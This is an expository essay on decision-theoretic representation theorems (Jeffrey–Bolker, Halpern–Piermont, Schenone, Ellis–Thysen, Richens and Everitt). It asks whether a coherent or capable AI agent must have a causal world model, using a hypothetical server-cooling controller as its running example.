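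Impartiality provides a test for equal probability. Cold and mild weather are equally desirable to the controller, because both mean a normal hall. The desirability of "cold or hot" is (0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75)/0.7, or about 0.93, while that of "mild or hot" is 0.9. The controller would rather learn "cold or hot" because cold weather is more probable than mild weather, which makes hot weather less likely given "cold or hot" than given "mild or hot". If the controller were indifferent between the two, cold and mild weather would have to be equally probable. Impartiality requires that this indifference persist when another proposition, such as "hot, and the power fails", replaces "hot".

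Broome admits that this justification already assumes expected utility theory, though he finds Savage's P4 no better in this respect. In *The Logic of Decision*, notes for a talk in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) lists doing without impartiality as one of two philosophical challenges for the theorem.

Bolker proved that if preferences over a suitable algebra satisfy the axioms, there are a probability measure P and a signed measure v such that

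A ≽ B if and only if v(A)/P(A) ≥ v(B)/P(B).

A signed measure adds up over incompatible propositions as a probability does, but it can be negative. Here the signed measure v(A) is the probability of A times its desirability, so U(A) = v(A)/P(A). In the weather example, v is 0.3 for mild weather and 0.15 for hot weather. Dividing their sum, 0.45, by 0.5, the probability of mild or hot weather, gives a desirability of 0.9 again.

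### Propositions without end

Bolker's algebra has to be complete and atomless. A complete algebra contains the disjunction of any set of its propositions, even an infinite set, such as "the first heads comes on an even-numbered flip". (Completeness of preferences is a separate condition.) In an atomless algebra, any possible proposition can be made more specific and remain possible. "Hot" divides into "hot and heads" and "hot and tails", and each of these divides again, so no proposition describes a world completely.

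A trained network can't literally have preferences over an atomless algebra, because with n bits of memory it has at most 2ⁿ internal conditions and so can't respond differently to infinitely many propositions. A defender might locate the algebra in the language the system uses, where any sentence can be extended with one more "and the coin lands heads". But a language model's input has a maximum length, and its preferences between two such sentences may become arbitrary long before they reach that length. It is more natural to regard the atomless algebra as a researcher's idealization, like the endless coin flips added to Savage's states.

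Several writers have proved versions of the theorem for finite algebras. Mongin and Baccelli (2020) argue in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* that these versions establish that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist, but not how tightly the preferences determine them. They count this against the whole approach. Someone who finds Savage's infinite set of states unrealistic can choose among several other theorems that yield the same rule with equally strong conclusions, but Bolker's theorem has few such alternatives.

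### How far preferences determine probabilities

Even with the full algebra, preferences don't determine a unique set of probabilities. Suppose the weather can only be mild or hot, and let any proposition that is certain to be true have desirability 0. One description of the controller gives mild and hot weather probabilities (1/2, 1/2) and desirabilities (1, −1). Another gives them probabilities (3/4, 1/4) and desirabilities (2/3, −2). With a fair coin to divide the weather further, the two descriptions compare as follows.

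| Proposition | P, with (1/2, 1/2) | U, with (1, −1) | P, with (3/4, 1/4) | U, with (2/3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Mild, or hot and heads | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |
| Mild or hot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot, or mild and heads | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| Hot | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

Both descriptions rank the five propositions in the same order, and they agree about every other proposition in the algebra too. In each row, probability times desirability comes to the same number. Bolker's uniqueness theorem covers all such cases. P′ and U′ represent the same preferences as P and U if and only if

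P′(A) = P(A)[cU(A) + 1] and U′(A) = aU(A)/[cU(A) + 1],

where a is positive and cU(A) + 1 is positive for every A. The table uses a = 1 and c = 1/2. Since desirability here runs from −1 to 1, c can be any number between −1 and 1, and the probability of mild weather can then be anything strictly between 0 and 1. The preferences do determine how probable two equally desirable propositions are relative to each other, because the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

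Savage's agent also ranks bets that pay a fixed prize depending on the weather. These rankings would distinguish the two descriptions, as long as the prize is worth the same in any weather. Jeffrey's agent has no such bets to rank, so an engineer can't tell from the controller's preferences whether it considers hot weather likely but not very bad, or unlikely but very bad.

The probabilities become unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit, because any c other than 0 would then make cU(A) + 1 negative for some proposition. Mongin and Baccelli find this requirement artificial, and Broome says it isn't clear what an agent's preferences must be like to satisfy it. A controller that cares only about a few conditions of a server hall doesn't satisfy it.

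The philosopher James Joyce proposed a different solution, which Jeffrey had considered earlier. Joyce's agent ranks propositions both by preference and by probability, and a condition ties the two rankings together. The resulting probabilities and utilities are as unique as Savage's. Mongin and Baccelli object that this abandons the main tradition of decision theory, which derives beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce welcomes that, because he doesn't think the rules of rational belief rest on the rules of rational desire. His approach is harder to apply to AI systems in practice, because a researcher would need evidence of what a system believes in addition to a record of what it prefers.

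### An agent inside its own world

The controller runs on a server in the hall that it cools, so its own calculations add to the heat. Some philosophers argued in 2025 that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework suits such agents better than Savage's does. In their view, which they call subjective naturalism, a decision theory should be rich enough to include every proposition the agent can consider, such as "I will run a long calculation tonight". It should also be austere, meaning it never makes the agent rank things it regards as impossible. Savage's framework meets neither requirement. In Jeffrey's, the controller's acts have probabilities as other propositions do, and the controller can leave out what it thinks can't happen.

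This austerity limits the agent to ranking propositions to which it gives positive probability. If "hot" had probability zero, "mild or hot" would be as desirable as "mild", although averaging puts it strictly lower. A controller that is certain it will run the fan on hot days can't compare this with keeping the fan off on hot days, even though that comparison seems to be what would justify its certainty. Mongin and Baccelli call the restriction unpalatable and note that zero-probability events matter a great deal in game theory and in decisions that unfold over time.

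### Utility without complete worlds

An atomless algebra contains no complete worlds, so a utility function can't take them as its inputs. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, considers this a strength. Demski argues against what the post calls reductive utility, the view that a rational agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, and that its preferences come from a computable function that assigns a number to each configuration. On that view, an agent that cared about beauty would need a utility function that could detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski would rather start from what the agent can think about, so that tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks and the agent evaluates events directly.

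The post's main example is an agent that gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility from a complete history of the world, because a program reading a history in which the agent hasn't pressed the button yet can never stop and report −10. But the agent can still calculate its expected utility with a little arithmetic. Suppose it starts with probability 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will do so on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press, and −6 after two.

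One reviewer agreed in a comment under the post that tying preferences to fundamental physics is a mistake, but thought that Jeffrey and Bolker only hint at a solution. They don't specify the language of the propositions or how an agent should revise their desirabilities as it learns. The reviewer also offered a variant of the example in which someone picks a computer program at random and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. The probability of any finite stretch of history is easy to compute, but no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed. Another commenter suggested a utility function with only two inputs, "pressed" and "never pressed". Demski answered that an agent perceives one day at a time and would probably build its concepts around that. Demski also conceded that the post had set up "a false dichotomy" by combining separate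 points about beliefs, utilities and computability.

The two views are mathematically closer than the post's title suggests. Samet and Schmeidler note that one can treat any Boolean algebra as a family of sets of states, then recover a utility for each state by differentiating v with respect to P. So the theorem doesn't rule out a utility function over worlds, but it does show that an agent can have coherent preferences without computing one. A researcher who looks for such a function inside a network may be looking for something that can be derived mathematically but that the network doesn't compute.

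### Good news and good effects

Desirability is defined through conditional probability, which measures how strongly one thing is evidence for another, not what an act causes. Suppose training left the controller with a tendency to run the fan in mild and hot weather but not in cold. This tendency depends on a sensor that the controller can't use when it estimates probabilities, and the tendency fails one time in ten, whatever the weather. The controller can tell from its logs how its fan settings have correlated with the weather, but it has no data on today's weather.

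| Fan | Cold, mild, hot given this setting | Desirability | Cold, mild, hot if the setting has no effect on them | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.9, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.945 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.725 |
| On | 0.1, 0.54, 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.95 |

Evidential decision theory, the rule Jeffrey originally attached to his framework, recommends the act with the highest desirability. Here it recommends keeping the fan off, because that would be good evidence of cold weather. But the fan doesn't affect the weather, so keeping it off is "auspicious but not efficacious", in the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Running the fan makes no difference on a cold day and helps on a mild or hot one.

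Broome accepts that this is a defect in a theory of decision but denies that it is one in a theory of value. An operator who heard that the fan would be off today would have reason to be pleased, and 0.945 correctly measures how good that news is. Some defenders of evidential decision theory go further and argue that a rational agent wouldn't make the mistake, because it would know what inclined it towards each act. If the controller could read its sensor, its choice would give it no further evidence about the weather. This reply depends on self-knowledge that a trained network may well lack.

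A more serious problem for the argument about AI is that the controller's probabilities and desirabilities don't reveal its causal beliefs. Imagine a second controller that thinks its fan affects the weather, so that switching it off makes cold weather 90% likely. It can have the same probabilities and desirabilities as the original for every combination of fan, weather and temperature. Yet given its beliefs it should keep the fan off, while the original controller should run it. More generally, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts, Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all structural causal models, the probabilities one would observe without intervening don't determine what interventions would do.

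### What causal decision theory adds

Causal decision theorists replace the conditional probability with a different way of supposing that an act occurs. Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, which credits the idea to Joyce, describes a family of theories that share a formula:

value of A = Σ P_A(S) U(A and S).

The sum runs over states S, and P_A is the agent's probability function on the supposition that A is true. If P_A(S) is the conditional probability P(S | A), the formula yields Jeffrey's desirability. In causal decision theory, supposing A changes the probabilities only of what A would causally affect. When the controller supposes that the fan is off, it moves the probability of "hot, fan on, hall warm" to "hot, fan off, hall overheated", so the probability of hot weather stays at 0.2. The formula then gives 0.725.

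Joyce proved a representation theorem of Bolker's kind for this whole family. Its inputs are the agent's preferences and comparisons of probability, both made under suppositions. An agent that satisfies the axioms therefore already has opinions about what would happen if it switched off the fan. The theorem turns those opinions into numbers but doesn't derive them from anything more basic.

Despite this, Joyce argues in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (published online in 2022) that even causal decision theory needs Jeffrey's account of desire as its foundation. One reason is that desirability doesn't depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The desirability of running the fan is 0.91 whether one divides them by weather (0.1 + 0.54 + 0.36 × 0.75) or by temperature (0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.75). Savage's method, by contrast, gave bad advice when an analyst took the hall's temperature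 as the state.

Mongin and Baccelli are less impressed by the freedom to treat any proposition as a state, an act or a consequence. They think blurring these concepts does nothing to solve their known problems, which call for keeping them apart. The fan example supports their point, because the causal calculation works only if someone has already identified the weather as something the act doesn't influence.

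### Interventions as further propositions

Adding propositions about interventions to the algebra might restore causes to Jeffrey's framework. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, defend the underlying idea with an example about aspirin. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, so even if aspirin did nothing, higher doses would go with longer headaches. To find the effect of assigning a dose, they add a second set of variables for a world in which someone assigns it. They assume that headaches are as severe there as in the observed world, that severity and dose determine duration in the same way, and that the assigned dose doesn't depend on severity. The effect can then be calculated with ordinary probability theory. In their model, the expected duration is proportional to the assigned dose raised to the power −c, where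 c is the strength of the drug, so a drug with c = 0 correctly has no effect.

They regard the do-notation as a useful shorthand for such assumptions, not as an indispensable addition to probability. The Gradient Institute's *Causal inference with Bayes rule* presents a similar approach. In the talk *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, Mohseni (2025) announced a general reduction of statements about interventions to statements about probability, and presented it as a challenge to Bareinboim and colleagues. The reduction needn't conflict with the 2022 theorem if it works by enlarging the set of variables, since the theorem concerns what one can infer from the observed variables alone. The causal knowledge would then be in the assumptions that link the observed variables to the new ones.

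For the controller, the new proposition could be "a random test sets the fan today". Given a random test, the fan setting is no evidence about the weather, so the desirability of "random test, fan off" is 0.725 and that of "random test, fan on" is 0.95. Desirability now agrees with the causal calculation. The controller will still choose badly if it regards its present choice as another instance of its old habit, but the algebra can now express the belief that the fan doesn't affect the weather.

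An observer who knows only the controller's preferences still can't be sure that the controller holds this belief, because the probabilities aren't unique. Desirability is still 1 for a normal hall and 0 for an overheated one. Bolker's theorem permits a change that multiplies the probability of each combination of test, fan and weather by 1 plus its desirability, then rescales the total to 1. Every preference stays the same. But given a random test, the probability of hot weather is now about 12% with the fan off and 18% with it on, as if the fan caused the hot weather. To rule out this reading, the observer needs separate evidence about the controller's probabilities or a richer set of preferences. Halpern and Piermont take the second approach in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, where the agent ranks interventions directly.

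## Deriving a causal model from preferences

Savage's theorem takes the causal equations as given, and the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem leaves them undetermined. Halpern and Piermont (2024) derive them from an agent's preferences over interventions, which comes closer than either theorem to showing that a coherent agent has a causal world model.

### Ranking interventions

The theorem starts from a finite list of variables, each with finitely many values. The agent's simplest options are interventions on any of the endogenous variables, including do[ ], which changes nothing. The agent can also combine options into plans of the form "if φ then G else H", where φ is any statement about the values of the variables before the agent intervenes, and G and H can be interventions or other plans. An example is "If the alarm is silent, keep the fan off".

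The cooling controller can turn the fan on, turn it off or leave it alone. It has four such choices for the temperature and three for the alarm, which makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 simple interventions. There also happen to be 36 full assignments, which give a value to each of the four variables. A plan may prescribe a different intervention for each assignment, so the controller has to rank 36³⁶ plans, or about 10⁵⁶.

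These options don't mention states or consequences. Halpern and Piermont build on a theorem from *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021). Bjorndahl and Halpern worry that the states and outcomes in a model like Savage's might not be the ones the agent has in mind. Halpern and Piermont describe an option only by what the agent sets and when, so the analyst needn't know in advance what it leads to, but still has to choose the variables.

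The representation consists of a causal model, a probability p(c) for each context c, and a utility u for each full assignment. Write G(c) for the assignment that results when the agent carries out plan G in context c. Then

G ≽ H if and only if Σ p(c)u(G(c)) ≥ Σ p(c)u(H(c)).

Suppose the controller has the same probabilities and utilities as before, except that a running fan now subtracts 0.1 from utility for electricity. One plan is "if the alarm is silent, keep the fan off". In cold weather the fan is off anyway and the hall is normal, which is worth 1. In mild weather the alarm is silent at first, so the plan turns the fan off and the hall becomes warm, which is worth 0.75. In hot weather the alarm is already ringing, so the plan changes nothing, and a warm hall with the fan running is worth 0.65. The plan's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.855, compared with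 0.9 for leaving the wiring alone.

Each plan is now an act in Savage's sense, with contexts as states and full assignments as consequences. But this time the theorem also yields the equations that link contexts to assignments.

### Reading an equation from an indifference

An observer can find out what the controller expects an intervention to do by checking whether the controller would be indifferent to a further intervention. Suppose the weather is mild, and the controller compares setting the fan alone with setting the fan and also fixing the hall's temperature by some other means. Its utilities are as follows.

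| Fan | Temperature left alone | T←normal | T←warm | T←overheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do[F←1] | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 | −0.1 |
| do[F←0] | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

On a mild day with the fan on, the controller is indifferent only to adding "T←normal", so it must already expect the hall's temperature to be normal. With the fan off, it is indifferent only to adding "T←warm", so it must expect the hall to be warm. The controller therefore believes that the fan lowers the temperature by one step in this weather. The observer can infer this from the preferences alone, and can recover the rest of the temperature equation by repeating the comparison for cold and hot weather.

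A value of a variable *fits* an intervention, in given circumstances, if the agent is indifferent between the intervention alone and the intervention combined with setting the variable to that value. For example, in mild weather "warm" fits do[F←0]. Halpern and Piermont state most of their axioms in terms of this relation.

### The five axioms

The agent's preferences over plans must be complete and transitive. As with Savage's events, a full assignment is null if the agent doesn't care what a plan prescribes for it. The axioms are then:

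- Cancellation: take two lists of plans, G₁ to Gₙ and H₁ to Hₙ, that for every full assignment prescribe the same interventions the same number of times. If Gᵢ ≽ Hᵢ for every i below n, then Hₙ ≽ Gₙ.
- Model uniqueness: in each context, at most one full assignment is not null.
- Definiteness: whatever the agent sets, at least one value of every other variable fits.
- Centeredness: if the agent sets some variables to the values they already have, the existing values of the others fit.
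- Recursivity: say that Y affects X if, in some circumstances, setting Y changes which values of X fit. No chain of such effects leads back to where it started.

Cancellation has much of the effect of Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose the controller likes "if it is hot, run the fan, otherwise do nothing" at least as much as "if it is hot, keep the fan off, otherwise do nothing". Cancellation prevents this preference from reversing when "silence the alarm" replaces "do nothing" in both plans. Cancellation yields probabilities and utilities over a set of states with no causal structure, and the other four axioms supply that structure.

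Halpern and Piermont's first theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if they have a representation of the kind above. The proof uses the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, on which "if the fan were off, the hall would be warm" is true if the hall is warm in the most similar world where the fan is off. Halpern and Piermont use the agent's indifferences to define, for each assignment, which others are most similar to it. Bjorndahl and Halpern's theorem then provides probabilities and utilities, and the last step converts the similarity ordering into equations, one variable at a time.

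The controller's utility includes a penalty for electricity use so that its preferences satisfy Recursivity. If it cared only about the hall's temperature, it would prefer on a mild day that no one switch the fan off, but would be indifferent if the temperature were also fixed. By the definition above, the fan and the temperature would then each affect the other, which violates the axiom. Yet this controller would still maximize expected utility over an ordinary causal model. Halpern and Piermont's main example has the same problem, because their Federal Reserve cares about inflation and employment but not about the interest rate itself. The axioms as worded therefore demand more than a causal representation requires, although the theorem presents the two as equivalent.

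### What indifference hides

The controller doesn't care whether the alarm rings, so its preferences are compatible with both "silent" and "ringing" under every intervention. But how it judges plans shows what it expects the alarm to do in normal operation. For example, it sees no harm in the plan "if it is mild and the alarm is ringing, overheat the hall", so it must believe that the alarm is silent on mild days.

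We can't infer from the controller's preferences what it expects the alarm to do after an intervention. Suppose the alarm were connected to a thermometer outside and rang only in hot weather. In normal operation it would behave as it does now. If the controller kept the fan off on a mild day, the original alarm would ring and the rewired one wouldn't, but the controller's preferences are the same in both cases. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible equations for the alarm in terms of the weather, the fan and the temperature, and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 of them are compatible with the controller's preferences.

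Halpern and Piermont exclude such cases with strong definiteness, which requires that, for every non-null assignment and every intervention, exactly one value of each other variable fits. They state that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the preferences to determine a unique causal model. The model is unique only for contexts to which the agent gives positive probability. If an agent is certain that U = 0, for instance, its preferences don't determine whether the equation for X is X = U or X = 2U.

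A controller that also disliked noise, so that a ringing alarm subtracted 0.05 from its utility, would satisfy the stronger axiom. But the axiom is demanding in general, because it requires the agent to care about each variable even when an intervention fixes all the others. An agent with a narrow goal won't satisfy it, since such an agent has no reason to care about most variables for their own sake.

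The gap matters for plans with several steps, but not if the agent chooses only once, because then every compatible equation leads to the same choice. For example, the plan "Keep the fan off, then turn it on if the alarm rings" would cool the hall on a mild day with the original alarm but not with the other one. Halpern and Piermont's theorem covers only single steps, and they leave sequences of interventions to future work.

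### What the theorem presupposes

The controller must rank interventions on every endogenous variable, including the temperature itself, although it has no way to keep the hall's temperature normal in hot weather. So Savage's problem of impossible acts returns. These comparisons can't be left out, because without them an observer can't tell whether the controller values the fan as a means or as an end. Suppose a second controller thinks the fan has no effect on the temperature but likes to have it running on mild and hot days for its own sake. With suitable utilities, it ranks every plan that sets only the fan and the alarm exactly as the first controller does. The two differ only over interventions on the temperature. On a mild day with the fan off, the first would want a separate device that kept the temperature normal, while the second would see no point in it.

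Halpern and colleagues later allowed for agents that can intervene on only some of the endogenous variables. But their framework takes the agent's beliefs and utilities as given, so it doesn't show how to recover them from the agent's choices.

Another presupposition is that the agent's actions are interventions, which change one equation and nothing else. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) looks for a justification in symmetry assumptions. In a data centre, actions could easily fail to be interventions. If manual control ran the fan at a lower speed than the automatic wiring does, then "turning on" a fan that was already on would warm the hall, contrary to centeredness. A tool call that switches off the fan might also alert an engineer, who then opens a window.

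Recursivity excludes feedback, but most real cooling systems rely on it: the temperature controls the fan, and the fan changes the temperature. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to use a separate variable for each moment, so that the temperature at one moment affects the fan a minute later. This adds variables, which increases the number of plans the agent has to rank. Even with four variables, completeness requires the agent to rank 10⁵⁶ plans. Most of these differ only in circumstances that the controller thinks impossible, but it might still have reason to distinguish 36³ = 46,656 of them. The number of plans is still finite, unlike the number of acts in Savage's theorem.

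### Doubt about the equations

In Halpern and Piermont's preprint, the agent may be unsure about the context, such as the weather, but not about the causal model's equations. The conference version keeps this assumption. The 2024 theorem provides a single causal model and a belief over contexts, although Halpern and colleagues (2026) describe it as providing a belief over causal models.

The conference version adds a way around the restriction. If the Federal Reserve doubts that interest rates affect inflation, the analyst can include an exogenous variable that switches the effect on when it is 1 and off when it is 0. Doubt about the equation then becomes doubt about the context. Halpern and Piermont admit that this may not suit applications in which the list of variables is fixed in advance. It also requires the agent to rank plans such as "if interest rates affect inflation, raise them",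 even though no instrument shows whether the condition holds.

They conjecture that the theorem would allow for doubt about the model if one dropped the axiom of model uniqueness. That may not be enough, because definiteness excludes some kinds of doubt too. Suppose the controller isn't sure whether it is the fan or a permanent air vent that keeps the hall one step cooler than the weather would make it. Both hypotheses predict the same readings in normal operation, so model uniqueness holds. But if the fan is off on a hot day, the controller thinks the hall equally likely to be warm, worth 0.75, or overheated, worth 0. The prospect is worth 0.375 to it, while fixing the temperature would give it 1, 0.75 or 0. No value of the temperature fits, so definiteness fails. (How such an agent should learn which hypothesis is right is a separate problem.)

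### Bets on variables

Schenone's *Causality* (2017) stays closer to Savage. The agent first chooses a policy, which fixes some variables and leaves the rest to nature, and then chooses a bet whose monetary payoff depends on the rest. For this agent, one variable is a direct cause of another if changing the first can alter the agent's bets on the second while the policy holds all other variables fixed. Suppose an analyst thinks that ability affects education and education affects earnings, with no other link between them. Changing someone's ability may then alter the analyst's bets on their earnings, but not if the policy also fixes their education, so for the analyst, ability isn't a direct cause of earnings.

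Schenone assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility under every policy, and adds three axioms:

- No variable causes itself, either directly or through others.
- However many of a variable's causes the agent already knows or has set, information about the remaining ones is still useful for predicting it.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent once the agent knows the causes of both.

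Given the background assumptions, these axioms hold if and only if a directed acyclic graph represents the agent's beliefs under all policies. The graph has arrows from causes to effects and no loops, and it is unique. A fourth axiom requires that, once the agent knows the values of all a variable's causes, it makes no difference whether someone set those values or merely observed them. With this axiom, the agent's beliefs about interventions match those calculated by Pearl's method.

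Bets solve the problem of the alarm, because a prize for predicting whether it rings gives the controller a reason to care about it. But the prize has to be worth the same whatever happens in the hall, and the policies must be able to set even the weather. Schenone also requires every combination of values to have positive probability. The data centre's equations make an overheated hall in cold weather impossible, so they would need some added noise.

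The decision maker in this theory is a researcher's statistical model, and the axioms are standards for choosing a good model. Schenone explicitly sets aside whether actual people obey the axioms. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a trained AI system to obey them.

### Choices from doctored data

Ellis and Thysen (2022), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, vary the data that the agent sees instead of the interventions it ranks. In their example, a doctor is considering an Alzheimer's drug that reduces plaques in the brain. The disease also involves tangles of protein. The doctor's data are simulated records of 80 patients.

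| | Patients without plaque | Patients with plaque |
|---|---|---|
| Without tangles | 18 of 30 healthy (60%) | 7 of 10 healthy (70%) |
| With tangles | 2 of 10 healthy (20%) | 9 of 30 healthy (30%) |

A doctor who believes that plaque causes tangles will compare all the patients without plaque, of whom 20 out of 40 are healthy, with those who have it, of whom 16 out of 40 are healthy. This doctor prescribes the drug. Another doctor, who believes that tangles cause both plaque and disease, compares patients with the same tangle status and then averages the results, which gives a 40% chance of health without plaque and 50% with it. This doctor doesn't prescribe the drug, so we can infer from the choice which causal graph a doctor is using.

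An analyst can test the doctor's causal beliefs by constructing a dataset in which, for example, plaque is statistically independent of everything else. If the doctor then becomes indifferent between treatments, every causal route the doctor sees from treatment to health must pass through plaque. Ellis and Thysen show that a finite number of such datasets reveals which variable the agent cares about, the shortest causal routes from the agent's action to that variable, any confounders (variables that influenced both past actions and something those actions affect), and the routes from those confounders. The rest of the graph makes no difference to the agent's choices. Those choices would again not reveal the alarm in the data centre, because it is an effect of the temperature and not a cause.

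This method is the easiest of the three to try on software, since an engineer can invent a dataset but can't produce a normal hall in hot weather. A language model that reads a table of patients and recommends a treatment fits the setting fairly well. A trained controller may not, because whatever it has learned about causes is in its weights and its decisions don't take a dataset as input. Ellis and Thysen also assume that the agent cares about a single variable and keeps its graph whatever the data show. Their main result covers only graphs in which any two direct causes of the same variable are directly linked.

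### The third premise

The third premise of the argument about AI was that the beliefs in an expected-utility representation amount to a causal world model. This holds for an agent that satisfies Halpern and Piermont's axioms, but only in the sense that the agent chooses as if it had such a model.

Ordinary coherence isn't enough to derive a causal model, however, because the causal structure comes from the four additional axioms. The controller that is unsure about its fan violates definiteness, but its doubts aren't irrational. It still maximizes expected utility over the two hypotheses, so it can't be money-pumped. The threat of exploitation therefore can't explain why a capable agent would satisfy all five axioms, and anyone relying on the theorem needs another reason to think it would.

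Halpern and Piermont present their theorem mainly as a way to test whether an agent's preferences are consistent with some causal model, though they also call the behaviour their axioms describe a benchmark of rationality. The test seems the better use of the theorem for AI. A system might fail it, and if it passed, its answers would show which equations it appeared to rely on.

A different argument for causal world models is based on what an agent can do. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that any agent able to generalize well across a suitable range of environments must have learned a causal model, at least implicitly.

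## Deriving a world model from competence

Richens and Everitt's proof is a selection theorem, a term *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes from John Wentworth. A selection theorem shows that any agent that performs well enough on a stated range of tasks must have a certain internal or informational structure, such as a model of its surroundings. The agent's preferences don't have to be complete or transitive, and it doesn't have to rank plans it could never carry out.

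Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's "good regulator theorem" (1970) shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby count this policy as a model of the environment, even if it prescribes the same action in every state. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, this is much weaker than the claim people often cite the theorem for, that whatever controls a system must contain a model of it.

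### Adapting to a changed environment

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes a single decision, such as a forecast, which doesn't affect its environment. Before the agent decides, someone changes the environment with a local intervention, which sets a variable to a constant or alters its value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. The change can also be chosen at random from several such interventions, each with a given probability. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision rule for the changed environment.

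Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, its decision rules determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence its utility. The model is exact when δ is 0, and for small δ its errors grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, they prove that anyone with an approximately correct model can find decision rules with low regret.

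The proof works by finding mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes. Suppose a program earns a point for correctly forecasting whether a server hall will overheat. Engineers force the hall to overheat with probability q and otherwise leave everything alone. The hall never overheats in normal operation, so the program should start forecasting overheating when q passes 1/2. Now suppose the engineers turn off the fan whenever they don't force the hall to overheat. Hot weather, which has probability 0.2, will then overheat the hall too. The total chance of overheating becomes q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches 1/2 at q = 3/8, so the program should switch there instead. An observer can work out from the two switching points that turning off the fan raises the probability of overheating from 0 to 0.2.

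The observer has to know the program's utility function, and the best decision has to depend on the environment. The theorem also allows for rare exceptions. For example, an agent may be able to ignore a variable without loss if that variable affects only the spread of an outcome, never its average. The theorem does not cover the alarm, which has no influence on whether the hall overheats, or the cooling controller itself, whose decisions change the hall. The most demanding condition is the range of changes the program must cope with, which includes interventions on the temperature itself, much like those Halpern and Piermont's agent must rank.

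### Either-or goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal. Their agent can act many times, and its actions affect what happens next. The environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states, at least two actions, and a probability P of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

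The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. In one example, a robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot goes looking for the engineer, its choice is evidence about how likely the repair is to work.

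In this setting, an agent is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth at most n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable. These definitions place no further conditions on the agent's training, architecture or rationality.

To extract a model, an observer gives the agent carefully designed goals and records only its first action. Suppose that running the fan at full speed in a warm hall makes the hall normal a minute later with probability 0.3. The observer wants to recover this number, and offers the controller two alternatives:

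- Begin by switching the fan on. Then run the fan at full speed in a warm hall on 50 separate occasions, with the hall becoming normal at most k times.
- Begin by switching the fan off. Then do the same, with the hall becoming normal more than k times.

The first action commits the controller to one alternative, so an optimal controller picks the more probable one. When k is 0, this is almost certainly the second, and when k is 50 it must be the first. The observer raises k until the choice changes. In 50 tries, the hall becomes normal at most 14 times with probability 0.447 and at most 15 times with probability 0.569, so the controller switches at k = 15. The algorithm subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of tries, giving an estimate of 14.5/50 = 0.29. Repeating this for every state, action and next state yields the whole table of transition probabilities.

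We can learn nearly as much from a worse controller. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can pick the less probable alternative only if that alternative is at least half as probable as the other. It can therefore pick either alternative only at k = 14 and k = 15, so the estimate must be 0.27, 0.29 or 0.31.

The general guarantee is looser. If P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

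Each try uses two sub-goals and the opening action uses one, so 50 tries correspond to a depth of n = 101. At this depth, the bound has the following values.

| True probability P | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.020 |

Longer goals can make up for poor performance. If an agent has a failure rate of 0.99 on goals up to a depth of 10,001, the error is still at most 0.07 when P is 0.5.

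In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability. An event with a 1% chance will probably not happen in 50 tries, so an optimal agent makes the same choices as if the event were impossible. Richens and colleagues note that agents needn't learn about such rare transitions. This matters for safety because an engineer may be looking for rare accidents in the agent's model.

### How much competence the proof needs

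Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that these goals are unnatural, and that succeeding at them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. No operator would ask for a hall to become normal at most 14 times out of 50. An agent could be very good at ordinary cooling and still handle such requests badly, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

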